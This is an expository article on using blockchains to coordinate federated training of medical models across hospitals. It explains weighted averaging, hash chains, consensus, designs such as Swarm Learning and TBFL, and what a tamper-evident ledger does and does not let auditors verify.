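# Blockchain-based coordination of distributed training on medical data: effects on privacy and auditability

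## Training across hospitals and the basics of blockchains

Federated learning trains one predictive model on data that stay at several separate sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends out only the result, a set of numbers called a model update. A coordinating machine, the aggregator, combines the updates into a shared model. In medicine the sites are usually hospitals. Many researchers have proposed adding a blockchain, a record that several parties copy and extend by a fixed procedure, to register the updates, control who takes part and leave a trail for auditors. *Securing Federated Learning With Blockchain in the Medical Field* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 papers, credits the combination with reducing model tampering, data leakage and the lack of incentives to contribute. These are quite different problems, and a blockchain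 affects some of them much more than others.

### Why hospitals do not pool their records

A model needs many examples of a disease to learn to recognise it, and a single hospital often has too few. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, use cancer as an example. The United States had more than 2 million new cases in 2025, but even California, the state with the most, had only about a tenth of them. For a rare disease, there may be no hospital with enough patients to train an accurate model.

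The classic remedy is to copy all the records into one database. The most familiar obstacle is legal, since the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union both restrict what hospitals may do with identifiable patient data. Hospitals also compete, as Wang and colleagues note, and some guard their data for that reason. Even willing partners must negotiate a long series of agreements, and someone must pay for the storage and computing. Shahsavari, Baseri and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Federated Learning and Blockchain in Health Care*, add that a single repository of patient information is an attractive target for attackers.

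Pooling medical data is even harder across national borders. The European Health Data Space, an EU initiative for exchanging health data between countries, is testing a federated model for patient care and for secondary uses such as research, according to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*. However, a harmonised central database has technical advantages where hospitals can lawfully build one, and Ellrott and colleagues warn that a federated model may not improve even as more sites join.

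### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. In each round, the aggregator sends the current model to the participating sites. Each site makes a set number of training passes over its own records, adjusting the model's parameters slightly at every step in the direction that lowers the error on those records. It then returns the new parameters to the aggregator, which averages them across sites to produce the starting model for the next round. With phones, the aggregator picks a random fraction of the devices each round, but a group of hospitals is usually small enough for all of them to take part.

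The average gives more weight to sites with more data. If site 1 has n₁ records and returns the value w₁ for some parameter, site 2 has n₂ records and returns w₂, and so on up to site k, and if n is the total number of records, then the new shared value is

w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·wₖ

If three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients, and local training gives a parameter the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 respectively, the average weighted by patient numbers is (1,000 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.4 + 6,000 × 0.7) / 10,000 = 0.56. An unweighted average would be about 0.43. The aggregator repeats this weighted calculation for every parameter. In the 2016 experiments, the simpler of the two networks for reading handwritten digits had 199,210 parameters and the other had 1,663,370.

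Weighting the average is justified because, if each hospital takes just one training step computed on all of its records, the result is exactly the model that one step on the pooled records would have produced. But exchanging millions of numbers after every step is slow, so federated averaging lets each hospital take many steps before it reports. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The result then no longer exactly matches a model trained on the pooled records, because after the first step each hospital is adjusting a slightly different model.

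The quality of an averaged model depends on how far apart the individual models have drifted. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read digits, each on a separate random sample of 600 images. Averaging the networks produced a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower error on the full dataset than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this condition because all sites begin each round with the same model.

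Those two samples came from one population, but different hospitals' patients do not. A cancer centre and a rural clinic see different diseases at different stages, and they may also use different equipment and record diagnoses differently. Such data is called non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed", and averaging models trained on it can give a poor result. Suppose two hospitals of equal size train a model with one parameter w, and the error is w² on the first hospital's patients and 9(w − 1)² on the second's. The combined error is lowest at w = 0.9. If each hospital trains until its own error is as low as possible, the first returns 0 and the second returns 1, and the average is 0.5. Further rounds do not help, because each hospital goes back to its own optimum every time. Fewer local steps per round would bring the result closer to 0.9 but would require more communication.

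Differences between hospitals' data cause several problems in training. Ellrott and colleagues give the example of a network in which one site has 65% of the cases and another 25%, each with a different case mix, so that the shared model absorbs the biases of particular sites. Ordinary training also shuffles its examples so that every step draws on varied data, but separate sites cannot shuffle their data together. An event that each hospital has seen once or twice remains rare at every site, even if the hospitals together have seen dozens. The review *Safeguarding biomedical AI* reports that federated averaging is still the baseline method, although it performs worse on such data, and names several remedies. One of them, FedProx, adds a penalty that keeps each site's model close to the shared one. Recording the updates on a ledger has no effect on these problems. An honest hospital with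 unusual patients can also distort the shared model much as a dishonest one could by deliberately sending harmful updates, which is known as poisoning.

### The case against a single aggregator

The averaging can run on an independent node or at one of the participating sites, as *Federated learning frameworks* explains. Either way, a single operator runs the server, and McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". Proposals to use a blockchain respond to three complaints about this arrangement.

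If the aggregator fails, training stops. Wang and colleagues add that it can become a bottleneck as more sites send it their parameters. For hospitals, this is probably the mildest of the complaints. Shahsavari and colleagues warn that coordination failures could disrupt clinical work, but a hospital that already has a working copy of the model can keep using it while training is down.

Its operator can also cheat. In the example above, an operator who left out the third hospital's update would produce 0.35 instead of 0.56. Each hospital knows only the value it sent and the value it got back, so it cannot tell that anything is wrong.

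Finally, only the aggregator holds the logs. If a model turns out to be harmful and the hospitals disagree about who sent what, an auditor has to rely on a file that the aggregator wrote and could have edited, even though the aggregator itself may be at fault. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the general point that when one party owns a ledger, its users must trust the owner to back it up, enter every valid transaction and leave past ones unchanged.

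Training without a central server does not require a blockchain. *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications* (Tajabadi, Martin and Heider, 2024) describes gossip learning, a 2013 method in which machines pass models along random paths through a network and average them along the way. It used no server or ledger, but needed hundreds or thousands of cycles to converge. Swarm Learning, a later system for hospitals and similar organisations, also lets sites merge their models without a fixed server, but uses a ledger to coordinate the sites.

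### Hash, block, consensus and smart contract

The main techniques behind blockchains are older than the name. In 1991, people were already using a signed chain of information to show that nobody had changed any document in a collection. Bitcoin, described in 2008 and launched in 2009 by a pseudonymous inventor, combined this idea with methods that let many computers agree on a common record.

A hash function turns a file of almost any size into a short string called a digest. Anyone who has the file can recompute the digest and compare the two. The widely used SHA-256 gives a digest of 64 characters, and even the smallest change to the input changes the output completely. For example, the digests of "1" and "2" begin 6b86b273 and d4735e3a. Nobody can feasibly calculate an unknown file from its digest or find two files with the same digest. Yaga and colleagues estimate that the entire Bitcoin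 network, at its 2015 speed, would have needed about 36 trillion years to produce one such pair. A hospital can therefore use a single line of text to identify an update of millions of parameters.

A block is a batch of entries with a header. The header contains a digest of the entries and a digest of the previous block's header, which links the blocks into a chain. Suppose that block 10 records the digest of a hospital's update and somebody later alters that entry. The header of block 10 no longer matches its contents. If the forger corrects the header, it no longer matches the digest in block 11, so the forger has to change block 11 and every block after it. A forger with the only copy could do this undetected, but when other parties hold copies, they can compare the digests and find the change. Participants also sign their entries with a private key, so that others can check whose key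 was used for each one.

The computers that hold copies of a blockchain need a way to agree on how to extend them, which is called consensus. In Bitcoin, computers compete to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computation, and the winner adds the next block (proof of work). Ethereum, another public blockchain, chooses who adds the next block partly at random and partly by how much of its currency they have put at stake (proof of stake). Organisations that know one another can use voting protocols that take less computation. *Hyperledger Fabric* (Androulaki, Barger and colleagues, 2018), which presents a widely used platform for such groups, gives the usual condition for protocols that must withstand nodes sending false messages: to tolerate f such nodes, the network needs more than 3f nodes in all. Four nodes can therefore tolerate one and seven can tolerate two, but the three hospitals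 of the example, with one node each, could not tolerate any. Fabric also accepts simpler protocols, which assume that a node may crash but will not send false messages.

A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger and run by the ledger's nodes. For instance, one could accept an update's digest only if a registered hospital has signed it, and close the round once all three digests have arrived. Every node must get the same result, or the copies of the ledger would diverge. Androulaki and colleagues report that early users of Fabric often saw such divergence and blamed the consensus protocol, but the cause was always a program that behaved differently on different machines. For the same reason, a smart contract cannot fetch outside information and works only with the data passed to it.

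Blockchains also differ in who may take part. Bitcoin and Ethereum are public, so anyone can read them, submit entries and help to add blocks. A permissioned ledger admits only approved organisations, which lets a consortium of hospitals restrict who reads it and remove a member that misbehaves. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), tells organisations to favour permissioned blockchains because they make it easier to allocate responsibility clearly. However, someone must control admission to a permissioned ledger, and Yaga and colleagues point out that the owner or consortium behind it can replace any number of blocks.

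In both kinds of blockchain, the nodes can agree on an entry that is false. Consensus settles which entries the nodes recorded and in what order. Fabric's ordering step works "irrespective of transaction semantics", that is, without regard to what the entries mean. Separate checks can establish that an entry has the right format and a valid signature, or that it satisfies a smart contract, but they can't verify what happened at the hospital. If the first hospital enters that it trained on 1,000 patients when it had 100, every node can hold the same correctly signed but false statement. Yaga and colleagues describe this as a limit of digital systems in general, since there may be no way within the system to compare an input with the event it reports.

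### Five properties to keep apart

Shahsavari and colleagues offer the blockchain's audit trail, decentralised trust and smart contracts as a remedy for poisoned models, leakage from updates and coordination failures alike. These problems arise in different places, so it helps to consider a ledger's effect on each of the following separately.

Confidentiality concerns what outsiders or other participants can learn about patients. Keeping the records in each hospital helps, but model updates can still leak information, and a ledger that copies those updates to more parties lets more people inspect them.

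Integrity of the record means that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed once it has been added. Hashes and multiple copies directly support this. Integrity of the contributions means that each hospital trained honestly on genuine data. A ledger doesn't ensure this, because it can preserve a poisoned update as reliably as a good one.

Correctness of the computation is a separate property, which means that 0.56 is the right result for the three updates and the patient counts. Anyone who can see these inputs can check the result by redoing the sum, but showing them to everyone weakens confidentiality. The local training is harder to check because it uses records that the other hospitals are not allowed to see.

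Lastly, trust concerns whether hospitals, patients and regulators rely on a system, and whether they have good reason to. Yaga and colleagues argue that blockchains require trust, contrary to a popular notion. Users still depend on sound cryptography, competent developers, smart contracts without loopholes and participants who do not secretly collude. A hospital that joins such a network has to judge all of these, as well as the partners it would have to judge without a blockchain.

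## How a blockchain is connected to the training process

Systems that combine a blockchain with federated learning differ mainly in what the parties write to the ledger, who combines the updates, and whether the hospitals that train the model also run the ledger. In some systems, the ledger stores every hospital's model and its nodes average the models. In others, an ordinary central aggregator does the averaging and the ledger holds a few lines of text for each round. These choices largely determine who can read a hospital's updates and whom the hospital has to rely on.

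### Early designs

*ModelChain* (2018), an early proposal for medicine, aimed to replace the central server because it was a single point of failure and of breach. It used online learning, in which each new batch of data improves a model slightly, so institutions could take turns training one model instead of averaging separately trained ones. They passed the partially trained model to each other in the metadata of transactions on a private blockchain. An algorithm called proof-of-information determined the order in which they trained it.

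Later designs mostly returned to averaging. Kim and colleagues published BlockFL in 2020 for phones and similar devices. Each device works with a randomly chosen miner, a machine that adds blocks to the ledger. The miners cross-check the updates among themselves, and the ledger replaces the central aggregator, according to the survey by Wang and Hu (2021), *Blockchain-based Federated Learning*. DeepChain, by Weng and colleagues, added payments to devices and miners for their contributions each time the shared model changes. Participants also deposit tokens in advance and lose them if the system detects cheating, though Wang and colleagues consider it uncertain whether this is fair. In Biscotti, by Shayan and colleagues, participants elect a committee that filters out harmful updates before they reach the shared model. DeepChain and Biscotti both appeared in journals in 2021.

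Payments and elected committees suit an open network of strangers. Hospitals are few, licensed and usually known to one another, so a permissioned ledger is a more natural choice for them. Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues proposed one for healthcare consortia in 2019 and, according to Wang and Hu, kept a central aggregator. Swarm Learning followed in 2021, also with a permissioned ledger but without a fixed aggregator. Its ledger holds no model parameters, unlike ModelChain's.

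### Storing models or storing digests

The most obvious reason for keeping models off the ledger is their size. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. Its 25 million parameters take up about 100 megabytes, but public blockchains in practice limit a transaction to hundreds of kilobytes. At 500 kilobytes per transaction, one hospital would need 200 transactions to record one update. Three hospitals training for 100 rounds would produce 30 gigabytes, which every node would have to store. The digests of those 300 updates would total 19,200 characters.

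Most designs therefore record a digest of the model on the ledger and store the model elsewhere. Rangwala and colleagues name the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) as a common choice, a file-sharing network in which each file's address is derived from its digest. A single ledger entry can then be used to find the model and to check that nobody has changed it.

A hospital can also arrange the digests in a Merkle tree, which lets others check one part of a large model without downloading the rest. Suppose the model has four layers. The hospital computes a digest of each layer, then one digest of the first two digests and another of the last two, and finally a digest of that pair, called the root. Only the root goes on the ledger. Somebody who wants to check the first layer against the root needs that layer, the digest of the second, and the joint digest of the third and fourth.

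Parameters may be kept off the ledger for confidentiality as well as size. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) presents a design called TBFL and tests it on a small network with 4,225 parameters. At four bytes each, these take up about 17 kilobytes and would fit in one transaction. TBFL still puts only a digest of the parameters on the ledger, so that their confidentiality does not depend on who can read the ledger.

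Digests also have drawbacks. Somebody must keep the model files, because a digest cannot restore a lost file and an auditor needs the file to check it against the digest. The parties must also agree on an exact file format. If a hospital saves the same parameters at a lower precision, the digest changes completely, even though the model behaves almost identically.

A node that has only a digest also cannot check the update behind it. If two hospitals send the values 0.2 and 0.4 for a parameter and an attacker sends 900, the three digests look equally random. The miners in BlockFL and the committee in Biscotti can look for bad updates only because they have access to the updates themselves. Unless a consortium adds further cryptography, such as zero-knowledge proofs, it therefore has to choose between letting ledger nodes check the content of updates and hiding that content from them.

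### Fully, flexibly and loosely coupled designs

Wang and Hu sort the designs into three classes by how closely the ledger and the training are joined, and Wang and colleagues use the same classes in their review of medical systems.

In a fully coupled design, every site that trains the model is also a node of the ledger. The hospitals train the model, check one another's updates, compute the shared model and add blocks to the ledger, which stores both the individual updates and the shared model. Wang and colleagues give DeepChain as an example. Either a few selected sites or all of them do the averaging. If all three hospitals from the earlier example compute the average themselves, each gets 0.56, so a site that reports 0.35 is easy to spot. The drawbacks are that every hospital needs the computing power and storage to run a node, and that every hospital receives the others' updates.

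In a flexibly coupled design, the hospitals only train the model, and a separate set of nodes maintains the ledger. In the workflow that Wang and colleagues describe, a hospital sends its update to these nodes, which check it against a preset rule. The nodes then choose a temporary leader by consensus. The leader averages the accepted updates, the nodes store the updates and the new model in a block, and the hospitals download the model from there. In the review's workflow, hospitals encrypt their updates before sending them. Nodes must ordinarily be able to read an update to check its content, so encryption in transit protects it from outsiders but not from the nodes' operators.

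The 2019 architecture for healthcare consortia uses flexible coupling but keeps a central aggregator, so flexible coupling doesn't by itself remove the single server that hospitals complained about. Wang and colleagues call flexible coupling the predominant choice for real-world applications. Their review also finds that research mainly remains at the stage of simulations, prototypes and preclinical work, so this reflects what designers prefer rather than what hospitals use.

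The ledger has the smallest role in loosely coupled designs, where it stores data about participants' identity and reputation but no model updates. In 2019, Kang and colleagues proposed such a scheme, combining reputation scores with contract theory, the branch of economics that deals with designing incentives. As Wang and Hu describe it, the party that wants the model selects participants with a good record, receives their updates, checks them and averages them. The ledger stores the opinions on which the reputation scores are based. Wang and Hu conclude that training in such a system is not decentralised, and that the risks of a single point of failure and of leaked data remain.

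When the ledger's nodes or the training sites take turns aggregating, the system needs a way to choose the aggregator for each round. Rangwala and colleagues describe proof of quality, in which the participant whose model scores best on a shared set of test cases leads the round. They also warn that an attacker could corrupt the test cases or tune a model to score well on them. The method is awkward for hospitals because the shared test cases would have to be patient records.

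Aggregation can take place in stages as well. If the first two hospitals share a region, a regional server can average their values, weighted by 1,000 and 3,000 patients, to get 0.35. A national server then combines this with the third hospital's value:

(4,000 × 0.35 + 6,000 × 0.7) / 10,000 = 0.56

The result is the same as before, as long as the regional server passes on the correct patient count. This hierarchy reduces long-distance traffic, but it adds another operator who could change the result.

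The three classes do not cover every design, because each specifies both what the ledger stores and who runs it, and these can vary separately. In Swarm Learning, an institution can run both a training node and a ledger node, much as in a fully coupled design, but the ledger holds no updates. TBFL resembles a loosely coupled design, with a separate aggregator and a ledger that controls who takes part, except that the ledger also records a digest of every update.

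### One round of Swarm Learning

Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021) introduced the system in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* and tested it on blood samples and chest X-rays. They briefly describe the blockchain as a way to admit members, elect a leader and merge the models' parameters, but the merging itself happens off the ledger. Han, Ma and Han (2022) describe the components separately in *Demystifying Swarm Learning*. Training nodes hold the patient data and train the model. Network nodes run the ledger, a permissioned blockchain that uses Ethereum software, and track progress.

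A hospital first enrols through a smart contract, which accepts only parties that the consortium has authorised. In the version that Han and colleagues examined, the hospital's training node must obtain a licence from a licence server and a digital identity document from an identity server. It then registers with a network node, starts a file server for exchanging models, and announces that it is ready. New hospitals can join during training.

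Each hospital then trains the current model on its own records for a set number of batches, called the synchronisation interval. A batch is the small group of records the model learns from in one step. With batches of 32 records and an interval of 100 batches, the hospital with 1,000 patients goes through all its records about three times before the next merge, while the one with 6,000 patients goes through about half of its records. Choosing the interval involves the same compromise as choosing the number of local steps in federated averaging. The software can adjust the interval during training.

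At the end of the interval, the blockchain elects one of the training nodes as leader. The leader collects the models from the others and merges them once a minimum number of nodes, set by the user, is online. The software can merge by plain average, weighted average, median, minimum or maximum. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues mostly used the plain average, which gives 0.43 for the three hospitals, compared with 0.56 for the weighted average. (Their printed formula for the weighted average divides by the number of sites as well as by the total weight, which would turn 0.56 into 0.19, so it is presumably a misprint.) Every node then receives the merged model and begins the next interval.

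The models pass directly between the file servers of the training nodes. The ledger records only status data, such as the model's state and training progress, so little of the traffic involves it. In a test by Han and colleagues with four training nodes and one network node, each training node sent between 8.8 and 17.8 gigabytes, and the network node sent 17.7 megabytes.

So Swarm Learning has an aggregator, or leader, in every round, but not always the same one. The leader receives all the other hospitals' models and could leave out the third hospital's value, just as a central server could. An auditor might be able to use the status data to identify the leader, but not to verify that it averaged correctly. Rotation limits how often any one hospital has this power, but it also lets each hospital that leads a round see the others' models.

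The nodes may not take equal turns at merging either. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues wanted all members to have equal rights in merging. But when Han and colleagues ran eight training nodes, one of them handled 51 gigabytes of traffic in each direction and the others between 9 and 15. They suspect that the blockchain elected this node far more often, perhaps because the election favours nodes with a larger stake, as in proof of stake. They could not check because Hewlett Packard Enterprise had not published the source code for the election. They add that an attacker who noticed the traffic could concentrate on that node.

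Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues also credit the blockchain with "robust measures against dishonest participants". Controlled admission helps against outsiders, but if an enrolled member sends a harmful model, the merging rule matters more, because a median, unlike an average, limits the effect of one extreme value.

### One round of TBFL

TBFL keeps a central aggregator and uses the ledger to control whose updates the aggregator may include. This is meant to stop Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many participants to gain more weight in the aggregate. Tertulino and colleagues point out that hospitals are not anonymous, since public authorities license them. An issuer, such as a health ministry, a licensing board or the consortium's governing body, can therefore vouch for each one.

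Before training, a hospital shows the issuer its licence and accreditation. If these are in order, the issuer signs a credential that contains the hospital's address on the ledger, the time of issue and an expiry date. A smart contract called the registry checks the signature and the dates, and marks the address as authorised. The issuer can revoke the credential. Old credentials remain visible on the ledger, so anyone could copy one and resubmit it to undo a revocation. To prevent this, the registry accepts only a credential issued after the latest one it accepted for that hospital and after any revocation.

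A round then goes as follows:

1. The aggregator sends the current shared model to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and computes the SHA-256 digest of the resulting parameters.
3. The hospital sends the digest to the registry. If its credential is valid, the registry records the digest together with the hospital's address. Otherwise it rejects the entry.
4. The hospital sends the parameters themselves to the aggregator over a channel outside the ledger.
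5. The aggregator computes the digest of each update it has received and compares it with the one on the ledger. It discards every update without a match.
6. The aggregator combines the remaining updates into the new shared model.

Recording an update's digest on the ledger before the aggregator sees the update commits the hospital to that update. The hospital cannot replace it in the same round without leaving a second entry. If somebody swaps the file on its way to the aggregator, the file's digest no longer matches the one on the ledger. An update from someone without a credential has no digest on the ledger, so the aggregator drops it.

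The commitment covers only the parameters, not the number of records a hospital declares it trained on, which sets its weight in the average. If the first hospital declares 10,000 patients instead of 1,000, its update still matches the digest, and the average falls from 0.56 to about 0.39. The median, which Tertulino and colleagues recommend as the default, does not use the declared numbers.

Tertulino and colleagues prove that no update from a party without a valid credential can enter the shared model, on four assumptions:

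- The issuer is honest and nobody has stolen its signing key.
- The signatures and hash functions are secure.
- The ledger preserves its entries and eventually includes every valid one.
- The aggregator follows the protocol and combines exactly the updates whose digests the registry accepted.

The proof is simple because it mostly restates the access rules. Most of the practical difficulty is in the assumptions. An attacker can no longer create participants by generating keys and must instead deceive or corrupt the issuer. The last assumption leaves the hospitals as dependent on the aggregator as they were without a ledger. Tertulino and colleagues say that dropping this assumption would require either trusted hardware or a way to verify the aggregation. Their proof does not cover approved hospitals that send harmful updates, a case they test separately.

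The working prototype is also simpler in places than the protocol. In the training runs, the issuer itself checked credentials outside the ledger and added approved hospitals to a list. Tertulino and colleagues tested the version with signed credentials in separate trials of the registry, on a local machine and two public test networks. They have not deployed it on a permissioned network, the kind a consortium of hospitals would most likely use.

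### Which parties hospitals must still trust

The table compares these designs with ordinary federated learning. They all rely on the hospitals to train honestly on genuine records, which the table leaves out.

| Design | What the ledger stores | Who combines the updates | Do the training sites run the ledger? | Whom the hospitals must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning without a ledger | No ledger | A central aggregator | No ledger | The aggregator's operator, for both the averaging and the logs |
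| Fully coupled, such as DeepChain | Updates and shared models | Selected sites or all sites | Yes | Enough of the other sites to keep the consensus honest, and any site that averages alone |
| Flexibly coupled, such as BlockFL | Updates and shared models | Ledger nodes or a central aggregator | No | The operators of the ledger nodes, and the central aggregator if there is one |
| Loosely coupled, such as the scheme of Kang and colleagues | Identities and reputation data | Usually a central aggregator | No | The aggregator, and whoever judges reputations |
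| Swarm Learning | Status data | A training node elected for each interval | They can, on separate network nodes | The leader of each interval, the operators of the licence and identity servers, and the vendor's unpublished code |
| TBFL | Authorisations and digests of updates | A central aggregator | Not necessarily | The issuer, the aggregator and the ledger's operators |

Participants can avoid trusting a single aggregator only if every site repeats the averaging in a fully coupled design, or every ledger node does so in a flexibly coupled one. However, more parties then receive the updates. Swarm Learning and TBFL keep the parameters off the ledger but still rely on one machine in each round to average correctly.

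TBFL could control admission without a blockchain. The hospitals already trust the aggregator to discard updates without a valid credential, and it could also check the issuer's signatures itself. Tertulino and colleagues mention such an aggregator as the alternative to their smart contract. The ledger adds a list of authorised hospitals and submitted digests that the aggregator cannot secretly rewrite, provided that other parties run the nodes. If the aggregator's operator runs all of them, the hospitals have to rely on a record kept by the party they may want to check.

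## What a tamper-evident record lets an auditor check

Auditability is the extent to which somebody who took no part in the training can check afterwards what happened. An auditor investigating a faulty model may want to know whether anyone altered an entry in the log, whether entries are missing, who sent each entry, whether the aggregator used the recorded updates, and whether those updates came from the data that the hospitals named. The later checks generally need more evidence than the earlier ones, though the order is approximate, since a log can identify every sender and still have gaps.

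| What the auditor wants to establish | What a ledger of digests supplies | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered an entry | Linked digests, held in several copies | A copy or a recent digest from outside the group that runs the ledger |
| No entry is missing | The order of the entries that reached the ledger | A rule that nothing takes effect until it is on the ledger |
| The entry came from the named sender | A signature made with the sender's key | Confidence that nobody else had the key |
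| The aggregator used the recorded updates | Digests to compare with the files | The files, the weights and the exact averaging rule |
| The update came from the stated data | Only the hospital's own statement | Access to the hospital's records, or a proof of the training |

### Altered and missing entries

A chain of digests is good at exposing alterations but can miss some. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 actions by AI agents. They edited or deleted an entry at ten positions, and the chain exposed the change at nine of them. It missed the change to the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's digest. Adding a Merkle root for every batch of 100 entries exposed that change too.

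The other exception is a fork, in which the log's operator keeps two versions from some point on and shows them to different auditors. Each version is internally consistent, so checking the chain and the Merkle roots exposed none of the ten forks. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected them only by comparing each version with digests they had already published on a public blockchain. A consortium's ledger offers similar protection if the hospitals run their own nodes, because they must then agree on one version as the log grows.

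Missing entries are harder to detect. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studied a service that permits or refuses AI agents' actions and logs each decision in a hash chain. In a deliberately weakened version, the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk. Over five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that users had already received. Every chain still passed verification, because the loss only made it shorter.

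The normal version saves each decision before announcing it, and announces nothing if the save fails. Shaw tested it in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks, and found no announced decision missing from the log across 155,946 requests. But the faults left the log with 287 decisions that never reached the user and 4,548 that arrived after the deadline, so an auditor could not assume that a recorded action had taken place.

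TBFL, the design in which a ledger controls whose updates count, has a comparable rule: the aggregator discards any update without a digest on the ledger. In the training runs by Tertulino and colleagues, 3 of the 31,500 digests that approved hospitals sent never reached the ledger, and each time the hospital missed that round. The rule therefore kept unrecorded updates out of the model and rarely excluded honest participants.

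However, the record covers only the updates that the aggregator accepts. During the same runs, fake participants tried to submit 15,785 digests. The software determined before sending them that the contract would refuse them all, so none of the attempts appears on the ledger. An auditor who read only the ledger would not know that anyone had attacked the system. The ledger also would not show that a hospital had trained twenty models and submitted the one it liked best. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal because a recorder cannot provide evidence of events that never reach it.

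### Correct records of bad updates

A signature ties a ledger entry to a key, and a digest ties the entry to a particular file. Tertulino and colleagues tested both links by swapping an update after its digest was on the ledger and by attributing an update to the wrong hospital. The aggregator rejected all three attempts of each kind. An auditor therefore has good evidence of which hospital sent which update, unless someone has stolen a hospital's key.

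A ledger can also help identify the training software. In *A Framework for Verifiable and Auditable Federated Anomaly Detection*, Santin, Skarbovsky and colleagues (2022) put a digest of the packaged training program on a Hyperledger Fabric ledger, so each site can check that it has downloaded the agreed version. Each training task signs its results with its own key. However, the site runs the program on the same computer that stores the signing key, so a dishonest site could sign a result from different software. Santin and colleagues' belief that such a trail can help establish "without doubt" that a model came from the intended algorithm therefore seems too strong.

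Even with the right software, the data can be wrong. Suppose a hospital's export tool swaps the labels "tumour" and "no tumour" on some scans. If the hospital trains on them in good faith, records and signs the correct digest, and the aggregator uses exactly that update, an auditor will find nothing wrong on the ledger.

Tertulino and colleagues ran a similar experiment with records of hospital deaths instead of scans. The largest of ten simulated hospitals inverted its labels, so its model learned to predict death for patients who survived. With ordinary averaging, the shared model's mean AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.746. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The aggregator found no mismatch between updates and digests in any of these runs.

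The ledger would still help an auditor identify which rounds and which hospital to examine, but someone would then have to check the hospital's records. Adding a digest of the training data would not remove this step. The digest could show that the hospital had not changed its files since training, but it would not reveal the wrong labels in them.

Wang (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditor?*, makes the same point about company payments. If a manager approves a fraudulent payment and logs it as cleared by the fraud detector, "the blockchain faithfully records the false information". Wang addresses this by running the approval process itself as a smart contract, which releases money only after the detector's score and the approvals are on the ledger. In a simulated attack, a finance manager approved five suspicious payments totaling $50,000 to a vendor the manager controlled. The fraud alerts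 remained on the ledger, whereas the manager could delete them in an ordinary system.

This is probably the best case for a ledger, because the event that matters is the approval, which happens on the ledger. Training happens outside it, inside a hospital. Wang's fraud detector also runs outside the ledger, and Wang accepts that someone who took over its server could produce false scores, but couldn't hide that they came from that server.

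### When the members agree to rewrite the record

In *Secure and Transparent Audit Logs with BlockAudit*, Ahmad, Saad and Mohaisen (2019) argue that a ledger protects an audit log because an attacker must change the copies held by a majority of the peers. This seriously hinders an intruder or a single corrupt administrator, but not the peers themselves acting together.

Suppose three hospitals run a ledger, discover that round 40 produced a harmful model, and all want to hide it. They hold every copy of the ledger and every key needed to extend it, so they can rebuild it from round 40 onwards with correct digests. An auditor who arrives a year later would receive three identical copies of the forged record. Wang's security claims do not cover this case because they assume that an attacker controls at most a third of the nodes in a voting protocol.

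The remedy is for someone outside the group to keep a record. An auditor could run a node and keep a copy of the ledger that the hospitals cannot change, as Wang's prototype allows. Alternatively, the hospitals could regularly send the digest of their latest block to a regulator. If they later changed round 40 in their ledger, it would no longer match the regulator's digest from round 50.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain as the witness and project that recording 1,000 digests would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum. Members can still rewrite anything they have added since the last digest, and they can delay sending the next one. The protection against collusion comes entirely from the outside copy of the digests, so an ordinary log on one hospital's server would benefit just as much from having one.

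### Repeating a round with AuditFL

An aggregator can leave every ledger entry intact and still average different updates from the ones recorded. If it omits the third hospital in the earlier example and publishes 0.35 instead of 0.56, every digest on the ledger is still valid, and nobody can tell from the digests alone that the model is wrong. An auditor who has the three files and the patient numbers can find the error by recalculating the average.

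*AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) describes a system built around this kind of check. The system is meant for open networks that anyone may join, and it keeps a central aggregator, called the task coordinator. The coordinator first records the task and its rules on the ledger and pays into a reward pool. Each participant then reserves a ticket for the round and locks up a deposit. After training, the participant stores its update off the ledger and records the update's digest on the ledger against the ticket. At the deadline, the coordinator collects the updates, discards malformed ones, and scores and averages the rest. It then records the new model's digest, the scores, and the list of tickets whose updates it included.

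The tickets make some omissions visible. A participant that reserves a ticket and submits nothing leaves the ticket open and loses its deposit. If the coordinator leaves an update out of the average, the update's digest remains on the ledger.

The smart contract also settles the payments. If the pool for a round is R and a participant's score is s, its reward is

R · s^γ / (sum of s^γ over all included updates)

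where γ is a number between 1 and 2 that the coordinator fixes in advance. With a pool of 100 tokens and two participants scoring 1 and 3, the rewards are 25 and 75 if γ = 1, and 10 and 90 if γ = 2. The contract guarantees this arithmetic but not the scores, which the coordinator supplies. An auditor can recompute them only with access to the test cases, which for a medical model would again be patient records.

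To check a round, the auditor downloads each included update, checks it against its digest, repeats the averaging and computes the digest of the result. This digest must match that of the published model, so the auditor has to reproduce the averaging exactly. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last decimal place of a computer's result, which changes the whole digest.

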